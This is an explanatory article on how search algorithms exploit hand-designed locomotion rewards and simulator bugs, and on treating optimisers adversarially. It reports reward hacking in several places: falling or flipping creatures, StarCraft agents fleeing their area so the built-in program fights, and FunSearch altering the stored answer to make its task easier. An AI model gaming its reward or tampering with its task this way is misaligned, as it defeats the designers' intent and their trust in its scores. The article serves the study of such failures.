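# Hand-designed locomotion rewards under adversarial search: how optimisers exploit them and how far they can be tested in advance

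## What is a locomotion reward, and what does a search algorithm do with it?

A locomotion reward is a formula that scores how a legged robot or simulated creature moves. Engineers write one instead of specifying the movement itself. A search algorithm then tries out movements on a computer and works towards those that score higher. Karl Sims evolved walking, swimming and jumping creatures this way in 1994, and engineers now develop many controllers for four-legged and humanoid robots with the same method. Researchers call the formula a fitness function in evolutionary search and a reward function in reinforcement learning.

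A well-known weakness of this arrangement is that the movement that scores highest is sometimes not walking. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered first-hand cases from evolutionary search. They judged that the most common cause of surprise is probably a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select and what they actually selected. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected more cases from across machine learning, and they advise designers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

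### Policies, simulators and trials

The search adjusts the policy, the rule by which a robot turns what it senses into movements. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The policy's inputs include the body's speed and tilt, each joint's position and speed, its own previous output and 108 measurements of the nearby ground. It outputs a target position for each joint fifty times a second, and a simple controller converts the targets into motor torques. An operator steers the robot by sending a velocity command, such as one metre per second straight ahead.

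Learning to walk takes far more attempts and falls than a real robot can withstand. Most training therefore happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the body would move under gravity, friction and its own motor torques. Contact with the ground is the hard part to simulate. According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024), robotics simulators commonly approximate the robot and the ground as rigid bodies.

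Each attempt is called a trial, or episode. The reward formula produces a number r at every step, and the search algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected total, J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], over the T steps of a trial. In practice the algorithm also discounts later rewards. Rudin and colleagues multiply each reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so at fifty steps a second, a reward one second away counts about 60 per cent as much as the same reward now.

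Their trials last at most 20 simulated seconds, but a termination rule can end one sooner. ANYmal's trial stops when its body hits the ground; other set-ups stop when the torso drops below a fixed height. Stopping early saves computing time, and Dharna and colleagues describe a second reason for it. A robot might walk perfectly for ten seconds, fall, and thrash on the floor until time runs out, collecting penalties for wasted energy. In reinforcement learning, an action's value depends on the reward that follows it, so unless the trial stops at the fall, those penalties lower the value of the good steps that came before.

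A trial that runs out of time needs different treatment, because the robot has not failed. Rudin and colleagues add an estimate of the reward the robot would have earned if the trial had continued. This correction raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent in their tests.

### Two ways to climb a score

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. It runs each one through a trial, scores it, drops low scorers and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of high scorers. In the legged example that Lehman and colleagues give, the search measures how far each robot walks before it falls, then breeds from the controllers that travelled farthest. Many of the random changes do harm and selection removes them, while the occasional improvement spreads. In some experiments, including Sims's, the search alters the body as well as the controller.

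Reinforcement learning usually works on a single policy and uses more information from each trial. The policy's output includes some randomness, so the robot acts slightly differently in similar situations. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from a situation. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it brings more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it brings less. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for legged robots, also discourages large changes to the policy in a single update.

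The search makes a very large number of attempts. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots at once and adjusted the policy each time every robot had taken 24 steps. They made 1,500 of these adjustments in under 20 minutes, using about 147 million scored steps, or 34 days of simulated walking.

Evolution uses the score to choose parents, and reinforcement learning uses it to weigh actions. The designer's intentions affect either procedure only through that score and the set-up of the trial. The search does not need to examine the reward formula. Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, point out that PPO requires no derivatives of the reward or of the simulated physics; it uses only the numbers they produce. So no step of the search has to recognise a loophole. When a random variation happens to exploit one, the score rises and the next round contains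 more of the same behaviour. Dharna and colleagues write that programs which farmed points in a video game "did not know that this behavior was undesirable", and the same is true of a walking policy.

### The terms of a modern walking reward

Ha and colleagues state that there are no general rules for composing reward formulas. Designers usually use a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, in which each term measures one aspect of the movement. In the simplest convention, terms with positive weights are rewards and terms with negative weights are penalties. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a study of robots crossing obstacles, summarises the purpose of its reward as following the velocity command and avoiding whatever ends the trial.

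The main term handles the command:

r = exp(−|c − v|²/s²)

Here c is the commanded velocity, v is the actual velocity, and s sets how much error the designer tolerates. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, use s = 0.5 metres per second, and the formula of Rudin and colleagues is equivalent. A robot that matches its command exactly earns 1. An error of 0.25 metres per second reduces the reward to 0.78, and an error of 0.5 reduces it to 0.37. A robot that stands still when commanded to move at one metre per second earns about 0.02. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, explains that this shape is used because it is smooth and because its bound prevents a burst of speed from earning an unlimited score. A similar term rewards matching the commanded rate of turning.

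A robot may be able to match a target velocity by shuffling, with its feet barely leaving the floor. The bonus for the time each foot spends in the air encourages distinct steps instead, as *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) explains. Rudin and colleagues subtract half a second from each foot's air time before adding it to the score, so steps shorter than that lower the score. They wanted longer steps partly because these look better.

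Penalties then discourage ways of moving that would follow the command but strain the machine:

- The torque penalty is the sum of the squared joint torques. It favours gentle effort, and because of the squaring one violent push costs more than several mild ones adding up to the same torque.
- The action-rate penalty, |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|², compares the policy's output a at one step with its output at the step before. Jerky commands make it large.
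- The joint-limit penalty is zero while a joint stays inside a chosen "soft" range and grows with the distance beyond it.

A separate term encourages the robot to stay upright, through either a survival bonus for each step it does so or a single large deduction when it falls. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) uses the bonus for a simulated one-legged robot, which gets 1 point for every step in which its torso stays between 0.9 and 2.1 metres high and within a set range of tilt. Leaving either range counts as a fall and ends the trial. Sabatini and colleagues use the deduction for their two humanoids.

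They list the weights for seven robots. The selection below covers the terms just described. A dash means the robot's reward lacks that term.

| Term | ANYmal B, D (four legs) | Unitree A1, Go1, Go2 (four legs) | Unitree H1 (humanoid) | Unitree G1 (humanoid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Turning-rate tracking | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Foot air time | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
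| Joint torque | −1 × 10⁻⁵ | −2 × 10⁻⁴ | – | −1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Action rate | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Joint limits | – | – | −1.0 | −1.0 (ankles) |
| Fall | – | – | −200 | −200 |

Engineers set these weights by hand, training a policy, watching it move and adjusting them. The size of a weight means little by itself, since torques can be large and tracking scores never exceed 1. Even so, the choices vary widely, and the deduction for a fall is 10 in the quadruped reward of *MPC-Injection* (2026) but 1,000 in one of the rewards in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*.

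A reward designed for one robot does not always work on another. Rudin and colleagues could retrain on a close relative of their ANYmal without changing the formula, but for the lighter Unitree A1 they reduced the torque penalty, among other changes. The two-legged robot Cassie did not walk properly until they added a reward for standing on one foot.

### Proxies, exploits and three kinds of fault

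These terms are quantities that a computer can calculate, and the designer hopes that a high total will go together with the intended behaviour, meaning the movement the designer wants. Bora defines a proxy as a computable quantity that steers or judges learning in place of a physical target, so a locomotion reward is a proxy. To measure how far the proxy departs from the intended behaviour, researchers sometimes write that behaviour as a second formula, called the "true reward".

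Designers can seldom avoid using a proxy. Dharna and colleagues say this is because success may be too rare at the start of training to guide the search, or too hard to specify precisely. Walking can present both problems, since an untrained policy may almost never cross a room and "a natural gait" has no agreed formula.

An exploit is a behaviour that scores well on the proxy but is not the intended behaviour. Reward hacking is the process by which optimising the proxy produces exploits. An exploit may come from a misspecified reward, an underspecified reward or a flaw in the simulator. It helps to know which, because each needs a different fix.

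A misspecified reward scores an unwanted behaviour above the intended one. For example, Sims's first walking test measured average speed over the ground, and tall creatures that toppled over did well on it. Badly chosen weights can have the same effect even when the unwanted behaviour is as ordinary as standing still. Suppose that perfect tracking earns 1 point a step, and that the torque penalty is 1.2 points while the robot walks at one metre per second but 0.1 while it stands. Walking then scores −0.2, while standing still earns about 0.02 for tracking and scores about −0.08. Improving the search does not help here, because a better search finds standing still more reliably.

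An underspecified reward scores two behaviours about equally although the designer would accept only one of them. Rudin and colleagues seem to have had this problem with ANYmal. The policy always settled on a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, but the robot often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low. None of the nine terms in their reward covers body height or compares one leg with another. Retuning the weights eventually produced a gait they could use on the real robot. Sabatini and colleagues similarly report that high-scoring policies for the G1 humanoid did not always produce natural movement.

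When a reward is underspecified, the search algorithm can determine which gait the robot learns. Yi and colleagues trained Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot on one reward with two algorithms. Their own method produced a fairly consistent trot, while PPO tended towards a pronk, in which all four legs push off together. The difference persisted across random seeds and learning rates. The example is not purely one of underspecification, because their method generally scored higher than PPO, and some of the pronking may come from PPO stopping at a lower-scoring solution.

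A simulator flaw is an error in the simulated physics that permits movements impossible in reality. The reward formula itself may be sound. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nick Cheney and others evolved soft-bodied robots made of small cells. To save computation, the simulator advanced time in larger steps when a creature had fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, and during the long steps their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected any contact. The program then pushed them back out, which added energy that had no physical source and let the creatures vibrate quickly across the floor. The fault was in the simulator rather than in rewarding distance, and the researchers corrected it by increasing the damping at ground contact, raising the minimum body size and changing how the time step was calculated.

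Faults in the formula and faults in the simulated world can be hard to separate. Dharna and colleagues discuss a simulated game of hide-and-seek on an endless plane, where the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever. The researchers changed both the world and the formula, adding a boundary around the playing area and a penalty for going beyond it.

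## How did evolved creatures beat the first walking and jumping tests?

Karl Sims let the search design the body as well as the controller, which few robot engineers do today. In the short film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims shows creatures built from jointed blocks that swim, crawl, jump and follow a light. Each creature grew from coded instructions that specified the size of every block, the type of joint connecting it to the next, and a small network that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. A random change to the instructions could lengthen a block, add a limb or rewire the network.

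A population usually held 300 creatures. Sims tested each one for about ten simulated seconds, kept the best fifth and filled the other 240 places with their offspring, with the highest scorers producing the most. Runs lasted 50 to 100 generations, so a long run tried about 24,000 creatures and took around three hours on a 32-processor Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the time.

In the walking test, fitness was the creature's average horizontal speed. Sims used "walking" to mean any way of moving across land, so shuffling and crawling counted.

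### Why falling over scored well

Sims hoped his creatures would evolve limbs or snakelike motions to push themselves along. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over during the trial. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. Sims is one of the article's many co-authors, so the account is first-hand, though it appeared more than twenty years after the experiment. In 1994 he mentioned the problem in a single sentence, noting that a designer may have to stop land creatures from gaining speed by simply falling over.

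A uniform rigid pole gives an idea of what a fall was worth. Suppose that a pole of height H stands on end and pivots about its base. Its centre of mass starts at a height of H/2 and finishes on the ground, H/2 to one side. Over a ten-second trial the average horizontal speed is therefore

(H/2) / 10 = H/20 metres per second, with H in metres.

The pole moves much faster than this during the fall itself. Falling converts potential energy of mgH/2 into rotational energy of ½(mH²/3)ω², where m is the pole's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the rate of rotation on landing. Equating the two gives ω = √(3g/H). The centre of mass is H/2 from the pivot, so it lands at a speed of

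ωH/2 = √(3gH)/2.

At that moment it is moving straight down, and Sims did not count vertical motion. Its horizontal speed peaks earlier, at √(gH)/3, when the pole has tilted by about 48 degrees.

| Height of pole | Average horizontal speed over 10 s | Peak horizontal speed | Speed on landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.025 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.05 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 2.7 m/s |
| 4 m | 0.2 m/s | 2.1 m/s | 5.4 m/s |
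| 10 m | 0.5 m/s | 3.3 m/s | 8.6 m/s |

A slow walker that moves steadily at 0.2 metres per second covers two metres in the trial. If the test scored peak horizontal speed, any pole taller than about four centimetres would beat it. Under average speed, which Sims used, the pole has to be taller than four metres, twice the distance the walker covers.

At the start, a falling creature only had to beat the other creatures in a randomly generated population, most of which would hardly have moved. It did not yet need the four metres of height that would beat a competent walker. Its descendants could then improve easily by growing taller, because the length of a block was one number in the genetic instructions and every increase raised the score a little. Walking required several joints to push in a suitable rhythm. It also required muscle strength, which falling did not. Large bodies were at a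 disadvantage in walking because Sims made muscle strength grow with a block's cross-section while its mass grew with its volume.

Somersaults let even shorter creatures exploit the test. If the pole turns over its top end and lies down again on the far side, its centre of mass moves 3H/2, three times as far as in a plain fall. A pole of about 1.3 metres would then match the slow walker. But standing up on the other end takes as much energy as the fall released, so a somersaulting creature would have to lose almost no energy on landing or add a push from its joints.

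### How the settling phase worked

Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature fall before the test began. The program ran with gravity but no friction or muscle forces until the height of the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum. It then switched on friction and muscles and started measuring speed. By then a tall pole was lying on the floor, so it had no height left to convert into movement, and the distance it had fallen did not count.

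Switching off friction helps in two ways. Friction can hold up a body that leans on splayed legs, and without it the legs slide apart. A frictionless floor also cannot push a body sideways, so the centre of mass of a creature that starts at rest drops straight down and has no horizontal speed when measurement begins.

The settling phase removes only the height that a body loses under gravity alone. A tower with a broad base could in principle stand until the test began and then use its muscles to tip itself over. Sims encountered falling again in an experiment where pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube. The program again let each body settle under gravity, and it made taller creatures start further from the cube, but some creatures still evolved to reach the cube by falling forward onto it. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles describes exceptionally tall ones that won control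 of it this way. Whether these were exploits is debatable, since the contest rewarded control of the cube and the creatures did gain it.

Lehman and colleagues class the falling walkers as a case of a misspecified fitness function, but the fix did not change the formula. Average horizontal speed is a reasonable measure of walking for a creature that starts on the floor. It failed because the creatures could start with potential energy, and the search could increase that energy by making them taller. Someone who checked only the formula would have missed the fault, which was in the starting state.

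### Other movements that pay only once

Taylor and Massey had similar problems when they rebuilt the system in 1999 and early 2000, using ordinary PCs and a commercial physics engine. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes this work, which again used populations of about 300 and runs of 50 to 100 generations. When they scored swimmers by how far the centre of mass moved, many runs selected creatures that pushed once and then drifted to a halt. Other creatures began the trial folded up and unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without continuing movement.

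A single push or an unfolding, like a fall, gains distance only once. A one-off gain of d metres adds d/T to the average speed over a trial of T seconds, so it raises the average less in a longer trial. Taylor and Massey used trials of 10 to 50 seconds. In a 50-second trial, a falling pole would have to be over 20 metres tall to beat the slow walker. But longer trials take more computing time, and they point out that no trial length could guarantee that a creature would keep moving after the trial ended.

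An alternative is to give the end of the trial more weight, which Sims did for swimming, apparently with success. Taylor and Massey found that it helped somewhat, but their populations still got stuck fairly often. Creatures that pushed once did better than most of their random early competitors, so they took over, and there seemed to be no easy series of mutations from a single push to repeated strokes. A formula that ranked steady swimmers above drifting ones could therefore still fail, because the search might never produce a steady swimmer.

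They also tried scoring each creature by how far its least-moved body part had travelled. A creature then gains little by unfolding if one end of its body stays roughly where it was. They thought a sufficiently careful formula could presumably rule out every unwanted behaviour, but this conflicted with their aim of stating a goal in general terms and leaving the details to the search.

*Genetic Robots* (2006), a hobbyist's account, describes a longer struggle with a simpler system. The robots were two-dimensional frames of weights and springs, and some of the springs contracted like muscles. The programmer wanted a walking robot and changed the test or the program whenever something else evolved.

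| Test | What evolved | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the room | A tall stick that fell over | Starting state |
| Touch one wall and then the other, quickly | A very wide body that collapsed, touching each wall in turn | Starting state |
| Travel far in a fixed time, with no walls | A pogo stick | Physics: the heavy top fell too slowly |
| The same, with the gravity bug corrected | A leaning triangle that could not stop or reverse | Measure: the test did not ask for either |
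| Travel with the walls restored, each touch reversing the muscles' rhythm | An unstable body that started far to the right and fell flat to the left | Starting state |
| The same, ignoring up to the first half of the distance travelled | A walking machine | None apparent |

Several attempts to get rid of the pogo stick failed, including changing the strength of gravity from one generation to the next. The programmer then noticed a robot spinning as it fell and traced this to a mistake in the code. The calculation of gravitational force left out mass, so a heavy part fell more slowly than a light one. After correcting the mistake, the programmer could not get a simple pogo stick to evolve again on that test.

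The change that finally produced a walker resembles Sims's fix. Sims removed the body's stored height before the trial, while the hobbyist let the robot fall and changed the measurement so that early distance did not count. A four-metre pole that starts one degree off vertical lands in under three seconds, so it would gain nothing in the second half of a ten-second trial. A creature could still gain distance by balancing for five seconds and then falling, but none seems to have evolved here, and a plain stick could not have balanced that long.

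### Two ways to score a jump without jumping

In the jumping tests, the measure itself was at fault. Krčah's *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008) compared search algorithms on jumping, walking, swimming and following a light. Its creatures were similar to Sims's but ran in a different simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe two jumping measures that Krčah tried.

The jumping test originally scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of mass reached during the trial. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that did not move. If a creature's centre of mass is halfway up its body, a 15-centimetre creature that jumps 7 centimetres scores about 14.5 centimetres, while a motionless 30-centimetre tower scores 15.

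Krčah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start. A tower now scored nothing, because its bottom block stayed on the floor. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as high as before, but the experimenters saw no jumping when they watched these creatures move.

Each of these creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and turned over, so that the foot ended up high in the air. A falling body turns about its centre of mass, so with most of the mass near the head, the foot swings through an arc with a radius almost as long as the pole. Ten times an ordinary jump is about 70 centimetres, and a pole somewhat longer than that could lift its foot that high without pushing hard off the ground.

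Sims had scored jumping by the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. If Sims's program identified the lowest part afresh at each moment, the flipping pole would score low, because once it has turned over, its head is the lowest part and is close to the ground. Krčah's program used a similar measure, but it chose a block at the start and went on measuring it after it had become the highest part of the body.

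Another possible fix is to score how far the centre of mass rises above its starting height. Neither the tower nor the flipping pole would gain from that, but a creature that began folded up on the floor could still score by standing, much as Taylor and Massey's creatures scored by unfolding.

Both of Krčah's exploits depended on a search that could change the body. Training a policy for an existing robot cannot turn the robot into a tower, but the policy can still use the legs in many unwanted ways, as ANYmal's leg-dragging gaits illustrate.

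Such an exploit can also make a comparison between algorithms misleading. Krčah set a winning fitness value for each test and recorded how many evaluations an algorithm needed to reach it, up to 30,000. A flipping pole that passed the winning value would have counted as a success, and an algorithm that found one early would have looked efficient.

### Movement powered by errors in the physics

Some of Sims's own jumpers did leave the ground, but only because an error in the collision code threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way. The height measure worked correctly, because the creature's lowest part really was high above the simulated floor. Hayles describes what may be a related fault, in which creatures on land grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them. This worked because the simulator did not conserve momentum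 correctly. In reality, the two forces in such a blow cancel out and the body as a whole goes nowhere.

Sims's swimmers exploited a less obvious error in how the simulator calculated movement. A simulator advances time in small steps, and Sims at first calculated each step with Euler's method, which treats velocity and force as constant until the next one. This works well enough for slow movements, but in fast ones velocity and force change considerably within a step, and the errors accumulate. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

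A weight on a frictionless spring shows why fast twitching would pay. The weight's energy should stay constant as it swings. Under Euler's method, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (2πfΔt)²,

where f is the number of swings per second and Δt is the length of the step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, one swing per second adds about 0.4 per cent per step, and five swings per second add almost 10 per cent. After a second the slow weight has about 1.5 times its original energy. The fast one has about 12,000 times. Drag would restrain a swimming creature, but the error still grows steeply with the speed of the twitch.

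The system Sims eventually published used a more accurate method, which estimates its error and shortens the time step when necessary. It also shortened the time step when two bodies would otherwise overlap too deeply. In the simulator used for Cheney's vibrating soft robots, the length of the time step depended on the number of cells in the body, so the search could make the physics less accurate by changing that number.

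Lehman and colleagues group these cases under "unintended debugging". One comes from the video game *NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives*, in which players trained robots to find their way around walls. The robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game's physics engine and let them walk straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

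Repairing the physics was harder for Taylor and Massey, who were using another company's engine. Some of their creatures moved with forces too great for the engine to handle in steps of a twentieth of a second. Numerical errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. Shorter steps would have made the simulation more stable but slower. Taylor and Massey instead counted the engine's warnings and stopped the trial of any creature that caused too many. They also checked for implausibly high velocities. After later using other engines, they expected any evolutionary system of this type to need similar checks.

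Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. "Inevitably" is probably too strong, because a search can exploit a bug only if some creature happens to trigger it and scores better as a result. Harmless bugs may go unnoticed for years, and *Genetic Robots* admits that more bugs may remain in its program. Still, faults of this kind have continued to appear in new simulators.

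In *EC surprising us again*, a March 2026 post, a supervisor at a University of Tsukuba laboratory in Japan describes a student who was evolving soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm. The student sent a graph of the best fitness in each generation, which started low, rose and levelled off, as it should in a successful run. The supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot, which turned out to be flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulator. The graph had shown nothing like the suspicious tenfold jump in score that Krčah's poles produced.

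## In what sense is an optimiser an adversary?

The search found the bug in the Tsukuba simulator much as an attacker might have, although nobody was attacking it. Because of cases like this, Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to "adopt an adversarial mindset" and look for ways an agent could exploit design decisions that seem innocuous. They apply this advice to the whole experiment as well as the reward formula, because they trace bad outcomes to subtle interactions between the two. For example, Sims's falling creatures exploited their starting position. Dharna and colleagues want designers to test each new objective rigorously and repeatedly, and add that it should "remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation".

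This way of thinking has a longer history in computer security. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier linked to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. The identifier is a proxy for ownership, and his trick exploits it. He suggests asking whether someone could follow the letter of any given rule while getting around its spirit. Lehman and colleagues describe evolution in nearly the same words.

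*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives similar advice about rewards, listing several defences against reward hacking. Careful engineering may prevent some of it, though it will not catch every bug. Designers can also cap the reward, combine several rewards (by taking the lowest, for example) or set trip wires, which are planted weaknesses that they monitor. None of these is a complete defence. A cap on Krčah's jumping test would have stopped a flipping pole from scoring ten times as much as a real jumper, but at best the two would have scored the same, making the reward underspecified instead of misspecified.

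An optimiser has no intentions, but it deserves the same caution as an attacker because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can reach states that accidents would practically never produce. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program that receives one kilobyte of input. Of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would not misbehave before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood it might still find a bad input. The security professional in the dialogue says that "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part".

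### The argument for worst-case judgement

The case for treating a search algorithm like an adversary has four premises:

1. Somewhere, the reward departs from the intended behaviour.
2. The search favours a high score, whatever produces it.
3. An exploit is often easier to reach than the skill the designer wants.
4. A stronger search reaches more exploits.

If all this is true, a designer should judge a reward by the worst behaviour that scores well, and typical behaviour is a poor guide. In symbols, let R(π) be the reward that a policy π earns and V(π) its value to the designer. The adversarial test asks for

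W(c) = the lowest V(π) among all policies with R(π) ≥ c,

where c is the score of a successful training run. The reward passes only if W(c) is acceptable.

### Gaps that matter and gaps that do not

A locomotion reward is a proxy, so it is bound to differ somewhere from what its designer intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a formal version of this: if every policy is allowed, no reward can safely stand in for a different one, apart from trivial cases.

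Designers often leave out what seems too obvious to write down. Dharna and colleagues describe a policy that learned to control the plasma in a fusion reactor by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Human engineers knew to avoid this, but that knowledge was not built into the policy.

A gap causes trouble when it gives an unwanted behaviour a score close to or above that of the intended one. Other gaps can be harmless. For example, a reward might rank a robot that falls on its back above one that falls on its face, while the designer prefers the opposite, but training would eliminate both policies.

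The second premise is the most secure, because the search adjusts the policy using only the numbers the reward produces. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the fusion project, describes reinforcement learning as exploiting everything it can "without the notion of whether it's a bug or whether it's intended". The search therefore does not distinguish an exploit from an intended behaviour with the same score, and which one it finds depends largely on which is easier to reach.

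### When the exploit is the easier behaviour

Lehman and colleagues judge that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the desired outcome, and a random search finds simpler behaviours more often. Suppose a random change has a one-in-ten chance of making any one joint move usefully. If walking needs four joints to move usefully at once, about one change in 10,000 produces a walk, while an exploit that needs only one joint to move usefully turns up in about one change in ten.

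Dharna and colleagues report a clear case from the video game StarCraft II, where researchers trained agents to control army units in small battles. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going to plan. But the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought competently. Learning to leave an area is much simpler than learning to direct several units that must cooperate.

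Such cases show that an exploit can be easier than the skill, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection, and a run in which creatures learned to walk as planned would not have qualified. They suggest surveying practitioners to measure how common surprises are. Exploits were the exception with Krčah's first jumping measure, which usually produced real jumpers and only occasionally a tower.

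Which alternatives to walking are easy also depends on what the search can change. A policy for an existing robot cannot make the body taller, and its easy alternative may be standing still.

### What a stronger search changes

More search can make results better and then worse. Suppose a search tries behaviours at random and keeps the highest scorer. One behaviour in 10,000 is an exploit that scores 20 and is worth nothing. The rest are worth what they score, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 10.

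| Behaviours tried | Chance of finding an exploit | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 24,000 | 91% | 0.9 |

The last row has as many trials as one of Sims's long runs. Real searches build on earlier successes, so they may find an exploit much sooner than random sampling would, or never find it.

The decline occurs because the exploit's score is so far from its value. If the errors were small, normally distributed and unrelated to quality, a higher score would still indicate better behaviour on average. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form,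 in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the effect of stronger search experimentally. They trained policies on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated settings, none involving legged robots, and scored each policy with a separate formula for the true reward. Their main measure of search strength was neural network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

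| Setting | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
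| Covid policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari flying game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Atari flying game | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the case where average speed replaced commuting time, small networks let a car merge onto a motorway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The far more numerous motorway cars then kept up their speed, so the average rose even though the stopped car made no progress.

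Pan and colleagues also checked whether the faulty rewards were simply poor measures of the true reward. The two were positively correlated in three of the four set-ups they tested, all except the merging car. A reward can therefore agree well with the designer's wishes on typical behaviour and still lead to an exploit.

They varied other kinds of optimiser strength in one setting each. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward, and more Covid testing tended to lower it slightly. Longer training on the flying game's smoothness fault first raised the true reward and later lowered it, although the table shows no fall for that fault.

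These results only partly support the fourth premise. Four of the nine faults did no harm as networks grew, and with one of those four, larger networks did better on the true reward. In that case the policy earned reward for surviving while shooting little, and better flying also carried the plane past more checkpoints, which earned points in the real game. It is debatable whether the insulin result is an exploit. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which they were rewarded for doing, and the true reward fell only because the treatment cost more.

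*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical account of an agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. One example of harmless behaviour is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which would probably fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm. The theorems concern agents far more capable than any walking policy, so the catastrophes have no obvious counterpart in locomotion training. However, locomotion training may well have an intermediate best level of optimisation, like the one in the random-search example.

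Dharna and colleagues argue that the range of exploits also grows when a search produces computer programs. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs with a language model, located the correct answer in memory and altered it to make the task easier. A walking policy outputs only joint targets, so it cannot tamper with its own score in this way.

Stronger search can also favour the intended behaviour. With a better search, Taylor and Massey's swimmers might have progressed from the single push to steady strokes. A better search is more likely to find the highest-scoring behaviour, whether that is the intended one or an exploit.

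### Where the comparison with an attacker fails

An attacker tries to make the designer fail, whereas a search algorithm only searches for high scores. Suppose that walking scores 10, limping scores 9.5 and a gait that wrecks the motors scores 9. An attacker who needs a score of at least 9 would wreck the motors, which is the case W(9) measures. A perfect optimiser would choose walking, so the worst-case test would reject a reward that works. Real searches are imperfect and may stop at limping, so the designer still has reason to care about behaviours that score just below the maximum.

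An attacker can also read the code. Someone who studied Sims's collision routine could have worked out which corners to knock together, but the search had to happen to produce a creature that did it. Access to the evaluator's inner workings makes exploitation easier even for an ordinary search. Dharna and colleagues describe how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller for the video game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. The controller could use the network's hidden state, and it learned to move so that the monsters' fireballs either never formed or were extinguished, a policy that would fail in the real game. ANYmal's policy has no comparable input.

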